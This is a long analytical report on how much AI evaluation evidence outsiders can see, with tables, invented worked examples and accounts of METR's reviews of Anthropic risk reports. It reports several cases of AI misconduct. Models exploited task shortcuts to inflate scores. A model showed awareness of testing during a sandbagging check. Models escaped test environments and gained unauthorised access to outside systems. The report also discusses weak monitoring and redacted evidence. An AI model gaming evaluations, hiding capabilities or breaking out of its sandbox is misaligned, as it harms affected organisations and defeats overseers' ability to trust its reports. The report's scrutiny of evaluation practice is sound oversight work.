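The episode is still a good argument for caution with a first release. NIH had followed the best advice of the time, and it could not recover copies that people had already downloaded. Starting with strict access limits this risk, and the custodian can loosen it later, as NIH did. The argument supports controlling who receives the data more than it supports removing information, because HEI's team and the Study 329 team both saw far more detail than a public file could have contained.

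### The arrangements compared

The last two rows of the table add Framingham's restricted file, which is only one of the study's levels of access, and the pooled figures that NIH used to publish.

| Arrangement | Who sees what | What outsiders can check | What the public must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party (HEI) | A team chosen by an independent panel sees all surviving records | Whether the data file matches the original records, whether the published numbers are right, and whether other methods agree | That the panel chose well and the team reported everything important |
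| Locked remote system (Study 329) | Approved applicants, including critics, see detailed records but cannot take them away | In principle almost everything; in practice, as much as they have time to read | That the records they did not read are similar, and that the company supplied everything relevant |
| Sharing on request (journal rules) | Anyone whom the authors agree to help sees a cleaned data file | Whether the main results follow from that file | That the authors prepared the file correctly, and that trials with no shared data are as sound as the others |
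| Restricted file (Framingham) | Approved applicants see individual records with some people and details removed | New analyses that do not need the missing people or details | That the missing material would not change the answer, and that the original numbers were right |
| Pooled results (NIH before August 2008) | Everyone sees group totals and averages | Whether the published summaries are plausible and consistent | Everything about the individual records behind the totals |

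## What evaluation data do AI companies hold, and who may see it?

AI companies test their most capable models, known as frontier models, for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. They also test how the models tend to behave, for instance whether they deceive the people supervising them. The companies publish some of the results as evidence that a model is safe enough to release. Outsiders need records that only the company holds to check those results, just as critics of the obesity paper needed records held by others.

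Most of these records describe the behavior of AI systems rather than the health of patients, so promises like those Framingham researchers made to participants seldom apply. The companies have other reasons for keeping the records secret, some of which are stronger than others.

### What lies behind one published result

Suppose a company gives its new model five attempts at each of 100 computer-security tasks, and 150 of the 500 runs succeed. The company announces a 30% success rate. It would hold at least the following:

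| Record | In the invented example | What an outsider could check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 security puzzles, with the files and practice computers they need | Whether the tasks test the ability in question, and whether all of them can be solved |
| Prompts and settings | The model's instructions, tools, supporting software and budget | Whether the model had a fair chance to succeed |
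| Model version | An internal version from three weeks before release | Whether the result applies to the model people now use |
| Transcripts | 500 step-by-step records, perhaps including the model's reasoning | Whether the model solved the task, cheated, refused or held back |
| Scoring rules | A program that looks for a secret code in the model's answer | Whether a success deserved to count as one |
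| Score for each run | 150 successes and 350 failures, listed by task | Whether 30% is right, and how uncertain it is |
| Discarded runs | 50 further runs, which the company dropped because the software crashed | Whether the company left out inconvenient results |

The settings can change a result a great deal. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses the term "harness" for the software around a model, which determines what tools it can use, how it keeps track of earlier steps, and whether it can retry after a mistake. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.5 model did better on long security exercises when the harness condensed earlier work to help the model keep track of it. The UK's AI Security Institute found in a test that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance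 by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A company that tested a dangerous ability on a small budget could honestly report a low score, and a reader who did not know the budget might mistake that score for the model's limit.

Transcripts can reveal problems that scores alone would not, and correcting for those problems can change a score substantially. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. People then reviewed the runs and found that the model had exploited a shortcut in some of them instead of doing the work. According to OpenAI, the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting those runs as successes.

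A good result can also look less reassuring once someone has read the model's reasoning, which may show that the model knew it was being tested and so might behave differently elsewhere. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when it had reason to think high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these runs, and in none of the comparison runs, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it knew its behaviour was being tested.

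The score for each run matters even if nobody doubts the company's arithmetic, because the standard error can't be calculated from the overall score alone. Suppose the model in the invented example solved 30 tasks on every attempt and the other 70 on none. Repeating the attempts would add no information about how it would do on new tasks of the same sort, and the standard error of its score would be about 4.6 percentage points. If it instead had a 30% chance of solving each task on each attempt, the standard error would be about 2 points. Relatives in the Framingham data cause the same difficulty, because their results are not independent.

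The headline success rate excludes the 50 discarded runs. Including them would have put the model's rate between 27%, if all had failed, and 36%, if all had succeeded.

### Why companies withhold these records

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, that it cannot share everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information "could be useful to malicious actors, or is commercially sensitive". Its examples of commercially sensitive information are details of computing power and training.

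The worry about malicious actors applies most strongly to tasks and transcripts. If a test measures whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, the transcript of a successful run contains that help. The company could black out the dangerous steps, but an expert would need to read them to judge whether the model had succeeded. The worry is much weaker for a test of whether a model admits its mistakes, because few attackers would learn anything from the transcript.

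Evaluation tasks also lose their value once they are public, unlike medical records, which stay accurate no matter who reads them. If a company posts its tasks and answers online, a later model may learn them in training or find them with a web browser during the test, and then score well without having the ability the tasks are meant to measure. OpenAI calls this contamination and recommends private or newly written tasks where possible. The risk ends when the company stops using a task, so it is a reason to delay publication more than to withhold the tasks permanently.

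Trade secrets are harder for an outsider to assess. They can turn up in the settings, in the model's reasoning, and in technical output that seems harmless. Models produce text by assigning a probability to each possible next token. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that an evaluator who sees enough of those probabilities can work out facts about the model's size and design. The paper also mentions that an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A competitor with enough transcripts could train its own model to imitate them.

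Users' privacy is rarely a good reason to withhold a test that the company wrote itself. Privacy matters when a safety claim is based on what a model did in ordinary use, because transcripts of that use can include a customer's medical worries or an employer's unpublished code, and the people who typed them may never have agreed to let outside researchers read them. The Framingham methods of consent, redaction and controlled access apply fairly directly to these transcripts.

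Charnock and colleagues also list reputational damage among the risks to a company that opens its models to deeper inspection. The risk is real, but the public shouldn't accept it as a reason for withholding information. Outsiders can't tell whether a company cut a passage to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment, so someone independent has to read what was cut.

These arguments hardly apply to some of the records. The company in the example could publish its 500 scores, identifying each task by number instead of describing it, along with how many runs it discarded, why, and which model version it tested. That would not show attackers a method or give future models the answers. Competitors might learn how consistent the model is, but they already know its average score. The remaining objection is staff time, but preparing a table of 500 rows would take little.

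### What the public can read

The main public document is the system card, which a company publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that its system cards include outside assessors' findings "where possible and relevant". Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it uses its evidence to argue how dangerous its models are. Its August 2026 report has a redacted public version and a private version, and METR read the private one for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

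These documents most closely resemble the pooled genetic results that NIH used to post. Readers get totals and averages, usually with some account of the method, but few of the individual records behind them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test or whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

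### Proposed levels of access and assurance

Two papers from January 2026 propose scales for access beyond the public documents. Charnock and colleagues classify what an evaluator receives as access to the model, information about it, and time, and combine the first two into three access levels. They match these levels to three phrases in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice.

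| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Matching phrase in the EU Code | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | "Black-box": the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal | "best practice" | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | "Grey-box": the evaluator also sees some of the model's internal workings, such as its probabilities for the next token | Substantial | "the state of the art" | A significant jump in ability |
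| AL3 | "White-box": the evaluator sees all the internal workings and can train the model further | Comprehensive | "more innovative" | A step-change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

On this reading, "best practice" is therefore the least demanding of the three, and a company could truthfully claim to follow it while giving evaluators little more than a customer gets.

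The time evaluators get with a model varies as much as their access to it. Some see a model only after its release, while others get more than 20 working days beforehand. Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, evaluators can run existing tests but can hardly write new ones or find the cause of an odd result.

Access to a model mostly helps an outside evaluator replicate a company's evaluation, and a different result could come from a different harness or budget as easily as from a mistake by the company. To reproduce or reanalyze the original evaluation, the evaluator needs the company's own records. Charnock and colleagues include internal evaluation results and methods in the information a company can share, and argue that these let outsiders verify its claims more accurately.

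They also want evaluators to keep access to a model version after a newer one replaces it. Without that access, even replicating an evaluation may be impossible a year later. Keeping an old model running costs far more than archiving an old version of a dataset such as FHS-Net.

AI companies can give evaluators deeper access without handing over secrets by using a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment in which evaluators can run an analysis without seeing the model or data directly. Charnock and colleagues judge that such tools must become more efficient and easier to operate before evaluators can rely on them at scale. GSK's portal for Study 329 was a cruder version of this idea.

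Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which classify how much confidence a reader should place in an audit's conclusions. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation, including how it makes decisions about safety. At the top level, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

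They place the best current work at the first level, AAL-1, and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They recommend AAL-2, which requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's own statements, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. By their account, then, nobody could have assured the public as of January 2026 that a frontier company was not deceiving its auditors.

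The paper's plan for publication resembles Framingham's split between public pages and restricted records. The public would get a summary or redacted report, while the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators would get the full one. For the most sensitive material, a few members of the audit team might read it on the company's premises, or an AI system might summarise it for them. Several of the paper's dozens of contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo, and would gain from more auditing. They also know better than most people what companies have refused to show them.

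### Government institutes

Some governments have their own evaluators. Before OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, it gave access to the US AI Safety Institute, which tested the model's abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and to the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside assessors received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for launch. A published result should identify the exact version tested, partly because a finding about an early version may not hold for the one customers use.

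The US institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the company's work with CAISI and the UK institute with concrete improvements to its systems. Government testers have advantages that a nonprofit lacks, including staff with security clearances who can judge a weapons-related test. But what they tell the company helps the public only indirectly, and university researchers cannot reanalyse results that the institute and the company keep private.

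### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that, unlike other evaluators, these evaluators could watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release, and question staff directly. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them.

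The following month, Anthropic brought in a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people working in the company's offices, on its equipment and with its internal tools. The report also cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, who cautioned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If others can't repeat the evaluators' tests, the public has to trust the evaluators as well as the company.

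OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the writer Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September. OpenAI says the agreements meet a separate commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks that may well be true. If so, Altman's pledge was stricter than the accord.

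Embedded access most closely resembles the Health Effects Institute's reanalysis of the air pollution studies, except that Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators instead of leaving the choice to an independent panel.

Funding is another test of independence. METR is funded by donations and accepts no funding from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier companies, but it does use large amounts of free model access from these companies. The Health Effects Institute earned trust despite taking industry money, but it also had funding from a regulator to balance it.

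Evaluators with more access have more confidential information to protect. METR said in February 2026 that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models by animal codenames, such as "playful-panda", even in internal conversations. Only the researchers working on a model's evaluation can see its output. These precautions are sensible and probably make companies more willing to share, but they also mean that METR staff who aren't working on an evaluation may be unable to check its transcripts for mistakes.

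### The terms that decide what readers learn

An evaluator may see a great deal but be allowed to publish very little of it. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. METR is unusual in publishing many of its terms.

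METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, gives the fullest account. METR examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose.

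The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, but they had no right to approve the report as a whole. METR could therefore publish a conclusion that a company disliked, although perhaps without the facts that led to it. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

A company could also leave without an announcement at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. METR offered this option to get companies to join a new and untested process, but it may have introduced a selection bias that readers cannot measure. Four companies appear in the report, and an outsider cannot know whether a fifth began the process and left when the findings looked bad. In the study of journals' data-sharing rules, by contrast, the researchers knew how many trials were missing, so readers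 can work out how much that might matter.

The last important term is the redaction summary statement, a short note telling readers whether the companies removed anything important. The Frontier Risk Report includes one, which says that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions".

That is considerably more than Christakis and Fowler offered about their restricted file, because it comes from someone other than the data's owner and covers every conclusion in the report. It still depends on METR's judgement of what is important. METR acknowledges that the companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note marking the removals. A reader with a different question, such as how often one company's monitoring had failed, might have needed those details.

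METR also acknowledges that its dependence on good relations with the companies affected which redactions it contested. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Any careful author leaves out weak claims, but a company that the report does not criticize may still have problems.

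METR has since worked under both stricter and looser terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published on 20 October under an agreement that predated the embedded evaluators. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed the newer terms.

| | Review of 20 October 2026 (older terms) | Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Assessment of 5 November 2026 (newer terms) |
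|---|---|---|---|
| Could the company block publication? | Yes | No, but it could withdraw silently at an earlier stage | No, according to press reports of the agreement |
| What could it redact? | Any part of the review | Non-public information about itself | Any non-public information |
| What could METR tell readers about redactions? | In principle, only what Anthropic allowed | Whether they were important to the conclusions, in METR's judgement | Whether Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on what it removed |

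*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) is the press report on the veto. Under the older terms, readers would never have learned that Anthropic had blocked a review. Anthropic can still remove the evidence under the newer terms, but it cannot hide the removal.

### Two sets of expectations for reports

OpenAI's playbook, published on 29 May 2026, and METR's statement of its approach to risk assessment, published on 14 October, address different parts of the problem. The playbook focuses on what a report should contain. It recommends that evaluators state the claim they are testing, describe the tasks, identify the model, its tools and its harness, give the budget, and explain how they elicited the model's best performance. It also says they should report how they checked for cheating, refusals, contamination and deliberate underperformance, and how any confirmed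 cases changed the score.

This covers much of the inventory above, and a reader with all of it could judge whether a test was reasonable. But OpenAI does not ask evaluators to publish transcripts, the score for each run or a count of discarded runs, so an evaluator could follow every recommendation and outsiders could still be unable to recalculate the result. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has shared models' reasoning with METR and Apollo where they need it to look for deception. OpenAI leaves open how to evaluate claims about misalignment, or about what models tend to do as opposed to what they can do, which are often the claims outsiders most want to check.

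OpenAI also makes its recommended disclosures "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", without explaining who decides whether a concern is justified or whether readers should be told about it. METR fills that gap by reserving the right to reveal that a company redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. A report that met both sets of expectations would describe the test fully and flag any important evidence that was missing. But the playbook applies to outside evaluators' reports, and most results in a system card come from the company's own staff.

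### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found and how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer may redact these documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If it does, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

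This gives the public a weak version of a redaction summary statement, written by the company. The developer has to justify each redaction but does not have to say whether its conclusions depend on what it removed. SB 53's five-year record-keeping rule also seems to cover only what the developer cut from a published document. A transcript that never appeared in any draft is not a redaction, so the rule may not stop a company from deleting it. Missing original records limited the air pollution audits.

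New York nearly adopted a stronger rule. The version of its RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to replicate the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including on redaction. The amended act does not appear to include the replication requirement. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

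The EU Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the European AI Office a report on each model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. They must keep their documentation, including evaluation results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. Neither the Code nor the two state laws give outside researchers a right to see the full report.

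The Code does give the regulator more detail than averages. The report to the AI Office must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. Random selection stops a company from showing only its best runs, but five is a very small sample. If officials read five transcripts and found no cheating, they could be 95% confident only that it occurred in fewer than about 45% of the runs. The air pollution auditors' samples of 250 records gave far more assurance.

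## What happened when AI companies redacted the evidence?

Anthropic began publishing risk reports in 2025, and METR has reviewed several of them, each time reading material that the public could not. Its reviews show how much a conclusion about safety can depend on withheld evidence. In the spring of 2026, METR's conclusion depended very little on that evidence. METR agreed that the risks were low partly because of things anyone could observe, such as a model's uneventful weeks in public use. By the autumn, METR was trying to measure how fast Anthropic's unreleased models were improving, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

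### The first three reviews

The series started with a pilot report, in which Anthropic argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The stakes were low because the company had concluded that Opus 4 was not capable enough for its safety policy to require such a report. Anthropic (2025) removed some text from the public copy.

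According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without the redactions. It then answered METR's questions with further non-public evidence, some of it in conversation. METR judged the redactions justified on balance. Anthropic reported that METR endorsed its risk estimate but doubted some of the evidence and argument.

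METR also warned that its methods at the time would not have been robust against a company trying to game the review. A reviewer who compares two drafts can judge what the company cut between them, but not what it left out of both.

In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It disagreed most about Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests for whether the model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Opus 4.6 might have recognised some of the tests and behaved better during them. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour the assessment had missed, and inferred that there might be more.

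To illustrate this inference with invented numbers, suppose users report ten kinds of misbehaviour, six of which the company's tests had already caught. If users and tests find problems independently, the tests catch about 60% of all problems and miss about two for every three they catch. An outsider would need a list of what the tests caught to do this calculation.

METR would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public had not already been using it for weeks without a major incident. Readers could weigh that evidence themselves, regardless of what Anthropic had redacted.

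Anthropic revised the report after METR had read it, so METR published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions and recommended the first review. If METR had reviewed only the revised version, a company could correct weak passages before publication, and readers would never learn how good its original reasoning had been.

The next review was harsher. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development (R&D) in any field. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report's section on automated R&D did not adequately support this claim. One problem was that Anthropic had considered full automation but overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research well before that point, which could also be dangerous.

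METR also thought that a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model provided little evidence, because it had too few respondents, poorly framed questions and too few answer options. METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions unreliably.

Suppose a company asks 15 of its researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and all 15 say no. Even if the company chose them at random, it could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 18% of all its researchers would say yes. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a no when it summarised its real survey. In the invented survey, that mistake would lower the limit only from 19% to 18%. But someone who sees only the summary cannot find such a mistake, because it shows up only in the individual answers.

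METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because its own tests had suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do R&D in important fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating one.

This report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but did not review whether the company was right to leave it out. A report can therefore have almost no redactions and still lack most of the evidence, because the company never included it in the draft.

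METR had relied on the public record in both spring reviews, which only works for models the public can use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also covered unreleased models, and nobody outside the company could have noticed if one of them had caused trouble.

### The transcripts that Anthropic had missed

Even inside the company, a lack of known incidents may mean only that nobody has searched the relevant records. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic responded by reviewing its records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. On 30 July it described three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

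Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company used an AI agent to search its transcripts because there were too many to go through by hand and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

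In all four incidents, Claude was working on a test built by the same outside partner. According to the instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test was misconfigured and connected to the open internet.

The January incident happened about two months before METR's March review, in which METR took some reassurance from the absence of major incidents with Opus 4.6. The review was not wrong, because METR was referring to the model's public use and the incident happened in a test. But the reassurance would have been weaker if anyone had known about the incident.

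Anthropic's own staff discovered the fourth incident before METR had read the transcripts. To prepare records for an outsider, a company has to decide exactly which records belong in the set, and in this case deciding this was enough to expose a gap.

A random sample would probably not have exposed the incidents. If each of the three July incidents took up a single run, an auditor who read 250 of the 141,006 runs, the sample size in the air pollution audits, would have had about a 0.5% chance of seeing any of them. For a 95% chance, they would have had to read about 89,000 runs. Sampling is a good way to estimate how common a frequent error is, but a poor way to find a rare event. A sample of any size would have missed the fourth incident, because its transcript was not among the 141,006.

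Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

That is only partly reassuring. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The company also relied on Claude to judge the conduct of Claude models.

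### Withheld examples of weak monitoring

In its August report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning unintended aims. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed that argument for METR in October, using only the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review but removed nothing from it. After hearing from the company, the reviewers made minor changes but did not change their conclusions.

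Their best guess was that Anthropic was right. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The withheld evidence made a clear difference on one point. Examples found only in the internal version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version has a detailed appendix on monitoring, with a passage on its limitations, so a careful reader could easily have believed it covered the main weaknesses.

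METR could not describe the examples, but it told readers that they counted against the monitoring. This is more useful than saying only that the company removed something important, because readers know to lower their opinion of the monitoring, though not by how much. Anthropic also deserves credit for letting METR publish the criticism when it could have blocked it.

METR's overall conclusion did not depend on the missing examples, because a model that cannot cause a catastrophe is safe even if nobody monitors it well. As models become more capable, that argument will no longer hold, and the quality of monitoring will matter much more.

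### The November assessment

METR's most ambitious study of Anthropic came out on 5 November. METR examined whether the company's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the acceleration came from AI assisting the research. If AI speeds up the work of building better AI, which then speeds up that work further, progress could become too fast for safety researchers or governments to keep up.

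Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027* (2026) quotes METR calling its access "unprecedented". METR saw measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power Anthropic used in each area, test scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding it up, and forecasts for a future model.

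Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR could reanalyse the scores Anthropic gave it but could not freely rerun the tests behind them.

#### How much faster?

The main estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into a single scale. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with their rate of increase between March 2024 and October 2025. If scores had been rising by 10 points a year and then began rising by 19 points a year, the acceleration would be 1.9 times.

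| Estimate | Recent rate of progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Lowest and highest estimates from other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

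The confidence interval allows for chance variation in the scores, assuming that METR chose the right analysis. The wider range shows the results under other choices of analysis. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the acceleration, but at the lower end of the wider range the acceleration nearly disappears.

The estimate of 1.4 is also hard to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 would probably be an overestimate. It also suggests that Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. If so, those companies' scores could be a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. METR does not claim to know which explanation is right.

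One year of scores also makes it hard to distinguish a faster rate from a single jump. In the example above, the index would also rise by 19 points if progress continued at 10 points a year and one unusually good model added another 9. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at released models could argue that this happened, with one jump at a model called Mythos and no other change in pace. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule that out. Those scores also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, in an earlier company document, to about 1.9. Anthropic included them in the public chart, so it did release important evidence on this question.

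METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. If Anthropic is now improving its models at 1.9 times the old rate, that guess implies a rate of about 1.2 times the old one without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It thought causes other than AI had played a larger part in late 2025.

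Lorica adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. AI may be improving more slowly at the untidy parts of research, such as deciding what to study.

#### What Anthropic removed

METR wrote at the top of the assessment that it could share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

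METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR said it described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, either in that table or at the relevant place in the text. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing and which conclusions are affected. Christakis and Fowler do not appear to have published anything similar for the Framingham file. However, METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

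The next table compares some of what METR saw with what the public received.

| Question | What METR had | What the public received |
|---|---|---|
| Are the models improving faster? | Anthropic's internal test scores | The estimate of 1.9 times, with its uncertainty and a chart |
| Is AI the cause? | Internal analyses of the speed-up, data on computing power, and interviews | A guess of about 80%, and METR's confidence that computing power is not the explanation |
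| Will something slow the acceleration down? | An analysis of possible bottlenecks | The conclusion that METR saw no clear bottleneck; according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis |

The last row matters most for the future. AI might write experimental code ten times as fast, for example, but researchers would gain little if they then had to wait for computers to run the experiments. METR found no such bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration. Readers cannot judge how much weight that finding deserves because they cannot find out which bottlenecks METR considered or how closely it looked.

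METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations", and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. This ambiguity makes the redactions a bigger problem, because readers have to trust both that METR described the evidence honestly and that it used good judgement on matters where other experts might reasonably disagree. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast, which implies that some were not persuaded.

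Anthropic's reason for the redactions is stronger than ordinary commercial secrecy. If rapid acceleration is dangerous, publishing how Anthropic achieved it could increase the danger by helping other companies do the same. The company also had other interests at stake. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. Evidence of rapid progress might please investors but alarm regulators. Anthropic did not immediately respond to the reporters' questions.

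Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting the report at all. He reads METR as implying that its full case is stronger than the one it could publish. His observation that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration supports this somewhat, since the team was probably not just finding what it was looking for. Still, an outsider who raises their estimate because of the hidden evidence is relying only on trust in METR.

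Anthropic had faced this difficulty before. Its Mythos Preview model was a much larger advance than usual, and the company attributed the gains it could identify to human researchers, with no significant help from AI. It had interviewed the people involved to confirm this. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as calling those interviews its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive. Outsiders lack the records they would need to check Anthropic's explanation of its progress, whether it credits people or AI.

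### Two versions of Anthropic's own estimate

Anthropic had made its own estimate of the speed-up in the August risk report, and in this case the public and private versions can be compared. According to the public version, as Brinsa quotes it, AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa, METR used numbers from the private version to calculate what one of the company's leading indicators implied, and got 1.97 times.

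The public sentence is consistent with the private estimate, and Anthropic's belief that the estimate was probably too high also gives the sentence some support. But a reader of the public version could reasonably have guessed 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

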